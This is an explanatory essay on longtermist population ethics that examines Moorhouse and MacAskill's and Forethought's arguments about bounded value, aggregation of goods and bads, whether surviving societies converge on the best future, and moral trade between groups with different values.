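A defender can instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes to the universe. The value that exists elsewhere then doesn't affect how much humanity's contribution counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection is that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level, so choosing the dominated option seems plainly mistaken.

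Suppose distant civilisations have created either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Humanity must choose between a steady plan and a variable one whose results happen to depend on how much those civilisations created.

| Value elsewhere | Steady plan adds | Total | Variable plan adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 11 |

The steady plan leads to a universe worth 10 or 20, with equal chances, and the variable plan to one worth 11 or 21, so the variable plan dominates. But if the value of humanity's own contribution has a ceiling, and 10 units are worth half the maximum, the steady plan is worth 0.5 and the variable plan averages only 0.38. The ceiling removes most of the gain from adding 21 units instead of 10, so that gain can't make up for the case in which humanity adds just 1.

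Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same pattern in individual donors in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). Many people who want to do good are cautious about the difference they personally make, so they spread their donations or prefer fighting poverty to reducing existential risk, even when they expect the alternative to do more good. Greaves and colleagues argue that this caution conflicts with benevolence, because a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better.

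They also show that groups of such people can defeat their own cause. For example, a second civilisation might have a variable plan that adds 1 unit when humanity's adds 21, and 21 when humanity's adds 1. If both civilisations chose their variable plans, the universe would gain 22 units for certain. But each values its own steady plan more highly and chooses that instead, so the universe gains only 20.

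Greaves and colleagues don't claim that this kind of caution is always wrong, since people may have reasons for it other than benevolence. But those reasons don't support a ceiling on value, because the ceiling is a claim about which futures are better.

The online essay *Better difference-making views* defends modified versions of such views. One modification is to sort the possible outcomes by value before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes occur together. In the table, this means comparing the variable plan's better total, 21, with the better total without humanity, 10, and its worse total, 11, with the worse total without humanity, 0. Both differences are 11, so the variable plan beats the steady one. This removes the violation of dominance here, but it relies on a difference of 11 that humanity would never actually make. It also doesn't help the two civilisations,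 because each would still choose its steady plan whatever the other did.

### Adding goods and bads separately or together

Even someone who accepts these costs has to decide how the ceiling treats futures that contain both good and bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two methods. If g is the amount of good and b the amount of bad, *separate aggregation* applies the bounded function f to each and adds the results, giving f(g) + f(−b). *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies f once, giving f(g − b).

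Their example compares 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and none of bad. One unit of good is a star system like Common-sense utopia, and one unit of bad is a star system bad enough to cancel it out. The table gives the values for this example and for some much larger futures, with K set to 1 and a floor on bads at −1 that mirrors the ceiling on goods.

| Good star systems | Bad star systems | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
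|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10¹⁸ + 1 | 10¹⁸ | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, a great future is easy to reach when only goods count, but almost impossible once bads count too. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If it fills all of them and a single star system goes wrong, the future loses half its value, because one bad system is enough to bring the bads halfway to their lower limit. One system out of 10²² is the same share as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion. With a hundred bad systems, the future is hardly better than extinction.

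Raising the ceiling and lowering the floor to match makes this less extreme, but gives up the intuition that motivated the ceiling. If K is a million star systems, it takes a million bad ones to remove half the value, but Common-sense utopia is then worth only about a millionth of the best future.

Under joint aggregation, a future that contains bads can much more easily be great, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this view probably does make great futures easy to reach. They object to what they call "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies of bads and exactly enough galaxies of goods to balance them, its total value is zero, so it is as good as extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great, as the last two rows show for the case in which one good cancels one bad. It seems strange that one star could make so much difference to a future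 that large.

### Why badness seems to have no floor

The table assumed that bads have a floor, but the case for a floor is much weaker than the case for a ceiling. Forethought describes a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings whose long lives consist of excruciating suffering. Making this future ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, whereas making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better.

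Suppose civilisation is heading for Infernotopia, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before Infernotopia begins or make Infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But if there is a floor on how bad a future can be, and Infernotopia is already 99% of the way down to it, a 1% chance is enough. It would then be right to use the technology even with a 99% chance of multiplying the number of tormented beings by ten.

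Adding up goods and bads separately, with a floor on how much the bads can count against a world, has an equally ugly result. Once a world contains enough suffering, adding any amount more barely lowers its value, so the view implies that adding it would be worthwhile for the sake of a few extra pleasures.

Suppose that bads have no floor, and that each additional bad star system makes things worse by about as much as the one before. The values of negative futures could then lie anywhere from slightly to enormously below zero, with no reason to cluster at any point. Dichotomy would therefore be false, and the best available action might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. Both consequences undermine the argument from a ceiling to Maxipok.

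The other consequence is that survival may be bad in expectation. The ceiling limits the value of the best possible future to 1, while a future that devoted all 10²² star systems to suffering would be worth about −10²². If the probability of that future is more than one in 10²², the expected value of survival is negative, and promoting human extinction might be among the best things anyone could do. On a linear view, by contrast, a universe full of flourishing could offset a universe full of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that extinction would not be an improvement if aliens would settle this part of the universe in humanity's absence and would be even more likely to fill it with suffering.

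If goods and bads are added up separately and value has no lower limit, two bad star systems would outweigh any amount of good, even without an inferno. Any civilisation that spread widely would then probably be worse than no civilisation at all.

One reason to accept a ceiling on value is that it stops tiny chances of enormous goods from dominating every decision. But if value has no floor, tiny chances of enormous bads still dominate.

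### What defenders of a low ceiling can say

The intuition about Common-sense utopia may be more secure than the principles that count against it. Many people are surer that they shouldn't gamble away a wonderful world for a 0.1% chance of something grander than they are about separability or stochastic dominance. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that it "seems bizarre" to rank a very slim chance of a near-best future above a guarantee of an extraordinarily good one. They point out that someone with a linear view could add a rule against taking such gambles, but accept that it still seems wrong to judge the gamble better. However, people find it hard to imagine billions of galaxies, so their intuitions at that scale may be unreliable.

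A defender can also argue that scale tipping would almost never happen, because the goods and bads in a vast civilisation would have to balance to within a few star systems out of 10¹⁸ or more. The middle of the table shows a more serious problem for joint aggregation. A future in which 40% of all star systems are places of misery counts as almost perfect, and such a future could arise without any unlikely coincidence.

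Setting the floor further from zero than the ceiling, by a limited factor, might help. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates, based on draft work, that people who are uncertain about morality should give bads like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. A defender could use the upper figure and put the floor ten times as far from zero as the ceiling. If every surviving future were at either the ceiling or the floor, survival would then be worth having as long as the chance of the floor was below about 9%. This avoids the pro-extinction result for anyone who is reasonably optimistic, but a world near the floor could still get ten times larger without getting much worse.

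Separate and joint aggregation aren't the only possibilities. Tarsney and Thomas discuss variable-value views, on which a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a factor that grows with its size but has an upper limit. On such a view, one bad star system in 10²² would barely lower the value of humanity's future, because it would barely change the average. For the same reason, one extra utopia would make little difference to a universe in which good and bad were balanced. A future in which 40% of people were miserable would get a middling score, as most people would expect.

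But a defender who adopts this view loses some of the ceiling's intended benefits. Middling scores would be common if civilisations differed in how much misery they allowed, so the values of surviving futures wouldn't cluster near the top. The limit on the size factor also applies to miserable populations, so a hell ten times as large would again be hardly any worse. Large background populations also turn these views into critical-level views. To avoid this, the defender would have to count only humans and their descendants, which brings back the conflict with stochastic dominance.

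## Whether surviving societies would converge on the best future

In arguing that great futures are rare, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that future people will try no harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. If future people tried much harder, and knew what to aim for, most surviving societies might reach a near-best future even on a linear view. Dichotomy could then be true even if value has no upper limit.

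### A basin of attraction

Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity. Objects that pass a critical point fall into orbit or hit the planet, while others escape, and none stays suspended halfway. In the analogy, civilisations past Forethought's illustrative threshold of 1% of the possible value would be drawn close to the best future, while those short of it would drift towards zero.

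The comparison works only if a society at 5% of the possible value contains some force, equivalent to gravity, that keeps improving it until it is close to the best. People have suggested several such forces, including the causes of past moral progress, better moral reasoning with the help of advanced AI, and the tendency of very rich people to run out of things to buy for themselves.

Cultural evolution might also make societies converge, by pushing them all into the same form through competition, but that form need not be good. Beliefs that forbid their holders from holding any others and tell them to convert outsiders may spread faster than tolerant beliefs. Forethought also doubts that competitive pressures could make one kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand these pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

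### The dictator who doesn't care

Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* tests the idea on a world in which a single immortal dictator holds all the power. Competition doesn't constrain the dictator, so this society would end up near the best future only if the dictator discovered what is good and pursued it. The essay reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts expected this under the right conditions.

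Forethought thinks it very implausible that every dictator would converge on the best future. A dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs motivate people strongly, a dictator who likes their present goals has a reason to avoid acquiring new moral beliefs. They could surround themselves with people who never raise arguments for changing those goals, or commit their resources in advance to purposes that nobody can later change.

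A defender of the basin can answer that Bostrom spoke only of *sufficiently good* civilisations, and that a dictatorship isn't one. The reply is fair, but it needs an independent definition of "sufficiently good". If the phrase means "good enough to approach the optimum eventually", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it instead means reaching Forethought's figure of 1% of the possible value, a stubborn, fairly kind dictator can be a counterexample. A regime that keeps its subjects happy and achieves 5% of the possible value forever is above the threshold but never approaches the optimum.

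### What would have to converge

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought asks whether to expect "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". The convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they come to understand what makes the future good, and motivational if this understanding gives them a significant drive to pursue it. The question assumes "reasonably good conditions", in which nothing prevents people from producing a mostly-great future once most of them want one.

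Forethought counts only the desire to do whatever is best as convergence, because only someone with that desire has a reason to investigate what is best and then change course. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*, as opposed to *de re*, which is wanting the particular thing that happens to be good. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. Her motive is *de dicto* if she would switch after learning that something else was better, and *de re* if she would carry on regardless.

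### What past agreement and progress show

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moral views also seem to have improved over the past few centuries, for example on slavery and the position of women. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, societies tend to move from traditional values towards secular and self-expressive ones as they industrialise and then become post-industrial. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

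Forethought thinks this is weak evidence about the distant future. Agreement about health and wealth shows little about what people ultimately value, as with the rival theories of wellbeing. Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

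People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. MacAskill models this as a random walk on a plane, in which each person's views wander independently from a shared starting point. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection makes that distance ten times as large.

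The random walk assumes part of what it is meant to illustrate, because nothing in it pulls the walkers towards the truth. If good arguments drew everyone in roughly the same direction, longer reflection would bring people together. The model also treats every step as independent, whereas people who read the same books and consult the same AI advisers would tend to move together. Shared advisers would make widespread convergence more likely, though not necessarily convergence on the correct view.

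Past progress raises a similar problem, because people judge history by values that history gave them. MacAskill borrows an image from the scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which people along a beach at sunset each see the sun's reflection form a line pointing straight at them. Each could conclude that they were lucky to be standing in exactly the right place. Modern people may be making the same mistake when they notice that history has been moving towards their own values.

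Even if views have converged, the causes may not last. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because Britain industrialised before China did, or because the Allies won the Second World War. They may also have spread because industrial economies reward them, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Trade and the fear of war may have encouraged conformity. None of these causes would keep leading people to the truth about questions they have never faced. MacAskill also cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which he had not vetted. It found that Western countries and the rest of the world had grown further apart over 40 years in their views on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

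How much progress there has been also depends on the standard used to judge it. A total utilitarian could point out that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, and that factory farming didn't exist in 1900.

Many past reforms happened because the victims protested and organised, but chickens can't do either. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who will never exist can't object to not being created. On a more hopeful reading of the same history, factory farming persists mainly because ending it is costly. If substitutes became so cheap that almost nobody ate animals, people would no longer need to excuse the practice and would probably come to condemn it. Abundance could end other wrongs in this way if it made them unnecessary, but there is less hope for wrongs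 that remain attractive to rich people, as keeping obedient and contented digital servants might.

### Better reflection after advanced AI

AI systems far more intelligent than people might settle moral questions that philosophers have not been able to. Forethought quotes Bostrom's speculation that human brains are unsuited to philosophy, so that even the most celebrated philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. With enough AI labour, each person could run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Factual disagreements and errors of reasoning should become rarer, and much moral disagreement might disappear with them.

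Another question is which advice people would ask for. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely whether it is mistaken. Future people could likewise ask AI advisers to reflect within limits, taking a religion or the supremacy of human interests as fixed. Others might want no moral reflection at all. Most people, for example, would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of earnest thought, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

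Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good *de dicto* (whatever the good turns out to be) confusing, or would see their ideally reflective self as an undesirable alien. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years may not persuade them today, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy matters. Forethought offers no survey evidence for this claim about common attitudes, and attitudes may change once people have lived with wise advisers for a while. But its argument shows that better reasoning produces convergence only among people who already want to follow the reasoning wherever it leads.

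### Whether the very rich would spend their wealth on moral ends

Great wealth might bring out whatever moral motives people already have. Economists call a preference quasilinear if they can represent it as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral ends. The function f is strictly concave, which means that each extra unit adds less than the one before, while g is linear or nearly so. A second house is worth less to you than the first, but saving a second life is worth about as much as saving the first.

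For example, let U = ln(x) + y/10,000,000, where x is dollars of personal spending and y is dollars given to moral ends. An extra dollar of personal spending adds 1/x to U, and an extra dollar for moral ends always adds one ten-millionth. Someone with $100,000 gains a hundred times as much by spending their last dollar on themselves as by giving it away, so they give nothing. Once personal spending reaches $10 million, the two gains are equal, and every further dollar goes to moral ends.

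| Wealth | Spent on themselves | Spent on moral ends | Share for moral ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $990 million | 99% |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $99.99 billion | 99.99% |

The person in the last row is a million times richer than the one in the first, but both have the same preferences. Forethought thinks that the people who decide how society develops after advanced AI could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If the person in the last row cared a thousand times less about moral ends, they would keep the first $10 billion of a $100 billion fortune and still give away the other 90%. On this argument, only people with essentially no moral concern, who are rare, would not spend nearly everything on the good.

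The conclusion changes if the person also has a selfish preference that doesn't level off. Suppose they like owning galaxies, as a collector likes owning stamps, and each dollar they spend on galaxies adds two ten-millionths to their utility. They now spend $5 million on ordinary comforts and everything else on galaxies, and give nothing to moral ends, however rich they become. Extreme wealth therefore goes mostly to whichever preference levels off most slowly. If two preferences are exactly linear, all the money beyond ordinary comforts goes to the stronger one. Forethought mentions a desire to live as long as possible as another example of a selfish preference that doesn't level off.

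A desire that levels off for one person may not level off when many people share it. If you want to be the richest person alive, more money stops mattering once you are far ahead of everyone else. But if a thousand people want this, each of them will always want more money to get ahead of the others.

People can also spend resources on the wrong moral goals. Someone who cares only about building temples to their god has the preferences in the table, with temples in place of whatever is actually good. An idealist with a mistaken ideology may therefore use more of the universe's resources badly than a selfish person with ordinary tastes, who would be satisfied with less.

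Present behaviour gives the argument little support. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill notes that they give away a much larger share, perhaps 20–50%, of the money they don't reinvest. Some of the reinvested money may go to good causes later, so the 6% could understate how much they will eventually give. Still, if billionaires had a preference like the one in the example, almost all of them would plan to give nearly everything away.

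Over longer periods, selection for patience might favour moral ends. People who care about future generations as much as their own may save more and have more children, so people with their values could come to control a growing share of the world's resources. But patient people may also be selfish or devoted to a false creed. Forethought adds that this kind of selection is slow, and people may make the most important decisions before it has had much effect.

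### Why moral realism doesn't guarantee convergence

MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is true, reflective people have something to converge on, and Forethought agrees that this makes convergence more likely. But it expects the truth, if there is one, to strike most people as weird or even alien, because there is no particular reason for an objective standard to match what humans want. People could therefore know what is good without wanting it.

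The size of the gap depends partly on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists think you can't sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without becoming at least somewhat averse to it, while externalists think you can. Antirealists deny that there are objective moral facts. Forethought concentrates on antirealists who are subjectivists, meaning they hold that what is better depends on someone's preferences, either their present ones or the ones they would have after ideal reflection.

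| View | Would reflective people agree? | What could still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with internalism | Probably, if they heard the arguments | People avoid arguments that would change what they want |
| Realism with externalism | Probably | People accept the truth and don't act on it |
| Subjectivism about present preferences | No | People's preferences conflict, starting with each person's special concern for themselves |
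| Subjectivism about idealised preferences | Only if reflection leads different people to the same place | Different starting points and methods lead to different conclusions |

Charity illustrates both problems with realism on a small scale. Some people dislike hearing about their obligation to donate, perhaps because they fear being persuaded. Others already believe they have the obligation but don't donate.

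If antirealism is true, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but there is no objective moral truth that might have drawn people together. Even two people who both reached classical utilitarianism through reflection would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill cites Derek Parfit's observation that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. People could also differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories, or how far they are willing to move from their present values.

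If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, independently, they would agree on all of them only 12% of the time. Whether that matters depends on how much value each disagreement would lose. On a linear view where a few uses of resources are extremely efficient, one wrong answer could forfeit most of the value, so the agreement produced by shared human nature would be far too rough. Forethought compares the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. On a more easygoing view, rough agreement among humans might be enough.

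Forethought therefore doubts the common position that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. If the target is very narrow, human preferences can't guide everyone to it. Only something about the world itself could, such as far stronger arguments for the correct view, and that would probably guide other reflective beings too. So either many kinds of minds would converge or hardly any would.

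Some commentators told Forethought they expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. If many people felt this way, they could converge without any objective moral facts. MacAskill accepts that this is a reason for optimism but doubts that people's preferences will keep that structure, since everyone would have changed enormously by then. He compares the hope of ending up with similar preferences to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

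### Pooling evidence

Another reply concerns people with the *de dicto* motive, who want to do whatever is best. When they disagree about what is best, they disagree about what is true, whereas someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can share all their knowledge and still want different things. People with the *de dicto* motive can therefore treat each other's opinions as evidence. Agreement theorems in probability theory show that rational people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Future people with excellent information and reasoning might therefore settle on similar probabilities for each moral theory, and then act in similar ways.

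The condition that people begin with the same probabilities matters a great deal if moral evidence is weak, but little if it is plentiful and strong. Suppose one person starts out 90% confident that hedonism is true and another 10% confident. If they share evidence that is a thousand times as likely if hedonism is true as if it is false, they end up at 99.99% and 99.1%, so they agree for most purposes. If the evidence is only nine times as likely, they end up at 98.8% and 50%. Antirealists think there are no objective moral facts to have evidence about, although people might still pool evidence about what they would want on reflection.

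Some people hope for a more modest kind of agreement, in which everyone treats their own intuitions as slight evidence and defers to the average opinion of humanity. People's actions could then converge even if their intuitions never did, but this would not make the outcomes good. In a population whose members could copy themselves, the average would also shift towards whoever made the most copies. If everyone who wanted to do right shared the same mistake, surviving futures might cluster around 5% of the best possible value rather than at the high peak that Dichotomy describes.

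### Obstacles to acting on an agreement

Even widespread, accurate and motivating agreement might not lead to a great future. Forethought calls the obstacles "blockers". One is extinction. Another is that evolutionary competition, rather than human choice, might decide the outcome, even if everyone would have preferred something else. People with the right values could also hold false beliefs about the facts, especially if those beliefs spread easily and discourage doubt. Or people might make the most important decisions too early, leaving wiser successors unable to change them.

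A society might reach the best future without anyone aiming for it. Flight evolved more than once without any animal trying to invent it, and people who mostly wanted wealth for themselves and their families have made humanity far richer than it was a few centuries ago. Forethought thinks self-interest could work similarly if total wellbeing is all that matters and if good experiences reveal their goodness to whoever has them. Everyone would then want the same excellent experiences for themselves.

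Forethought sees some merit in both assumptions but isn't confident in either. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds so unlike ours that no human could have those experiences and remain the same person, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A self-interested person has no reason to create such minds, or any extra happy lives that don't benefit them.

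Useful goods raise the same difficulty. Knowledge may be good in itself, and almost any civilisation will want a great deal of it. But a civilisation that wants knowledge for its uses is likely to pursue less of it than one that values it for its own sake, just as someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a collector. Goods pursued for their usefulness can therefore make a future very good while leaving it far short of the best.

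### Reflection as the threshold

These objections count against the idea that surviving societies in general tend towards the best future, but a narrower claim may survive them and give Dichotomy new support. Some people argue that nearly all the value of a surviving future depends on whether humanity adopts a comprehensive process for working out what to do with it. One proposal is a "long reflection", a period of careful deliberation before anyone makes irreversible choices. Another is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The argument shares a premise with Cotton-Barratt's case for good reflective governance, that a society is unlikely to get every important factor right by luck. Its other premise is that a comprehensive process will put whatever resources it governs to nearly the best use.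 Surviving futures would then fall into two groups, depending on whether such a process guides them.

This gives the basin of attraction a clear boundary. In the toy model of five multiplied factors, the future of a society that leaves them to chance has an average value of about 0.03, while that of a society with a very reliable process could reach 0.90. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a fifth of survivors adopt a good process. The expected value of the future is then about 0.18. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.02, and so would raising the share of survivors with a good process from 20% to about 22.6%. Even if this version of Dichotomy is true, it supports working on reflection at least as much as on survival.

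The argument gives two sharp peaks only if the quality of reflection is nearly all or nothing. In the same model, a process that scores 0.8 on each factor achieves 0.33, and one that scores 0.9 achieves 0.59. Societies that reflected moderately well would fall between the peaks. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world in which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, and treats a long reflection as one way to achieve it. He suggests that existential risk would be very low there, that many moral views could flourish, and that people would make major decisions thoughtfully. A society could have each of these features to a greater or lesser degree.

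A defender can answer with Cotton-Barratt's point that people with a good process will replace it only with one at least as good. Mediocre processes might then improve until they were as good as possible, as the basin requires. This is plausible for a process that is open to criticism of its own methods. But a society that reflected carefully while refusing to question its founding religion could be just as stable, and it would have no tendency to improve on the points it refused to question.

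The argument also relies on the process reaching the right answers. That is a reasonable hope if moral realism is true and the moral evidence is strong. If moral antirealism is true, the result depends on whose values go into the process and how the participants choose to reflect, so a future that its builders regard as nearly perfect could be almost worthless by the standards you would hold after reflection.

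Finally, a society can reflect well but only partly act on its conclusions. If value is linear in resources and the best uses are worth far more than the others, a society that devoted 40% of its resources to the best uses and the rest to ordinary purposes would have a future worth about 40% of the best possible. That future would fall between the two peaks even though the society's reflection had worked perfectly.

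## What happens if resources are divided among groups with different values

The possibility of dividing resources between the best uses and ordinary ones gives Forethought a general argument against Dichotomy. Groups with different values could form very different societies, and they might take separate territories in space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Call the groups that use their resources in the best way "optimisers". Suppose they control a share s of all resources, and the others achieve a fraction r of the best efficiency. On a linear view, the future is then worth

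V = s + (1 − s)r

If the best uses are a thousand times as efficient as the ordinary ones, r is 0.001 and V is almost equal to s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The extremity thesis therefore doesn't guarantee two peaks. A tendency to converge on the best society doesn't either, as long as some groups stay outside the basin of attraction. Individuals may also split their budgets among selfish spending, real moral goods and mistaken moral causes.

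Small changes in influence can change the share s. If s rises from 0.30 to 0.31 and the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected value of the future rises by 0.009. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, with s at 0.30, adds only 0.003. Forethought gives the example of slightly increasing the representation of better moral worldviews when space settlement begins, assuming that the initial division of resources lasts. Such a change doesn't count as reducing existential risk, because a slightly smaller share for the optimisers isn't a drastic loss.

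The argument shows that intermediate futures are possible, but not that they are likely. If one group usually ended up with everything, s would nearly always be close to 0 or 1, and the two peaks would remain. Forethought expects a mixture because star systems may be easy to defend, so no group could conquer the rest, but Forethought gives no probability for this. Even in a winner-takes-all world, survival would not be enough for a great future, because the outcome would depend on which group won.

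### Whether many groups average out

A critic in the online discussion of the paper argued that dividing resources finely enough would support Dichotomy. With a vast number of independent territories, good and bad results would even out, so all surviving futures would have about the same total value. The top priority would then be to avoid extinction until the division takes place.

The arithmetic supports the first part of this objection. Suppose there are n equal groups, each is independently an optimiser with probability p, and non-optimisers produce nothing. The expected total is p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses p = 0.1.

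| Number of equal groups | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that the total is between 0.09 and 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 99.9% |

With 10,000 groups, the futures in which humanity survives are almost identical, with totals close to 0.10. A best feasible future is only as good as the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is a total of about 0.11. By that standard, almost all of the futures in which humanity survives are mostly great, and about half are near-best.

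The second part of the objection, that survival is then the priority, doesn't follow, because people may be able to change p, the probability that a group becomes an optimiser. It could depend on how much moral reflection people do before the division, what kind of AI advisers they consult, and who takes part in settlement. With a 10% risk of extinction, the future has an expected value of 0.09. Removing the whole risk would raise it to 0.10, and so would raising p from 0.10 to about 0.111. If p rose to 0.12, the totals would cluster around 0.12, more than six standard deviations above the old peak. The distribution would still have two peaks, but people would have moved the upper one, which Dichotomy rules out. A forecast that includes a real chance of a much higher p also has a higher 99.99th percentile, and a total of 0.10 may then be far from mostly great.

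The averaging also depends on the groups being independent. If they all learn from the same teachers or the same AI systems, p itself is uncertain, and adding groups doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. The expected total is still 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.08 even with 10,000 groups. The groups must also be similar in size. If one group holds half the resources and 9,999 others share the rest, the total is about 0.55 when the large group is an optimiser and about 0.05 when it isn't.

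The critic also thought the average would be hard to influence, and this is a better argument for putting survival first. Turning one group into an optimiser adds only 0.0001 to the value of a surviving future, so it takes about 11 such conversions to match cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. Someone who can only persuade groups one at a time may well do more good by working on survival. Changing p is promising only if people can affect something that many groups share.

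### How moral trade works

Groups could also bargain instead of each using its resources in its own way. The philosopher Toby Ord named this possibility "moral trade". *Moral Trade* starts from two children who would each prefer the other's packed lunch and so both gain by swapping. People with different moral views can also both gain from an exchange, because each may think the result is better by their own view. In an example from the online reference entry *Moral trade*, Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives up meat, Greg gives 1% of his income, and both think the world has improved.

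Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical exchange between groups with different values. Most people hold common-sense views, which imply that a Common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a Common-sense utopia while the minority settled all the other galaxies.

To see how both sides gain, suppose the majority starts with 90% of every galaxy and the minority with 10%. The majority gives the Milky Way 99% of the weight and all the other galaxies together 1%. The minority weighs all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. For simplicity, assume each side thinks the other's use of resources is worthless.

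1. Without trade, the future is worth 0.90 on the majority's view and 0.10 on the minority's.
2. The minority gives the majority its tenth of the Milky Way, which adds 0.099 on the majority's view.
3. The majority gives the minority its nine tenths of all the other galaxies, which subtracts 0.009 on the majority's view.
4. The future is now worth 0.99 on the majority's view and almost 1 on the minority's.

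The future is now near-best whichever of the two views is correct. A smaller minority can bargain too, though it has less to offer. If it starts with 0.1% of everything, its part of the Milky Way is worth just under 0.001 to the majority, which would give up at most about a tenth of the other galaxies for it. That trade could still increase the minority's share a hundredfold.

Groups can differ in which kinds of star system they value, how soon they want resources, and how much risk they will accept. Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups' values at once. For example, hedonists might want a society full of bliss, while another group wants one full of wisdom. If each group controls half of the resources and works alone, each achieves 50% of its ideal. If they can work together to create beings who are both blissful and wise, each group might rate the resulting society at 90% of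 its ideal.

Forethought expects some of today's barriers to trade to disappear. Superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, and delegates working on everyone's behalf could search for bargains with almost no effort. If so, a mostly-great future might require only a minority of people to want what is best. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

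### When trade does little on linear views

The exchange of galaxies works because the majority cares little about distant space. If both sides have linear views and value every galaxy equally, neither has anything it would easily give up. Hybrid goods are also less likely to help. If each view's best use of resources is very specific, one arrangement probably can't come close to both. People whose views look similar may even have less to trade with each other. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship but follow different gods. Each could probably strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other, since nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

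According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), two parties with equal resources and linear views can each at most double the value they get by trading. A hundredfold gain would require an arrangement that was nearly ideal according to a hundred different value systems.

If the correct view is linear, much depends on how many resources its followers control compared with other people whose desires never level off. Very few people today want things on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. But great wealth and long reflection could give many others linear preferences, some of them selfish. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people are altruistic when the bargaining takes place, about 10 in N people with roughly linear preferences will be altruists.

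Suppose people with linear preferences buy out everyone else cheaply. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists end up with about 1% of the resources. For altruists to control half, one person in twenty would have to be altruistic, and they would all have to agree on the best use. So trade could multiply the influence of good values many times and still leave the future far short of mostly great.

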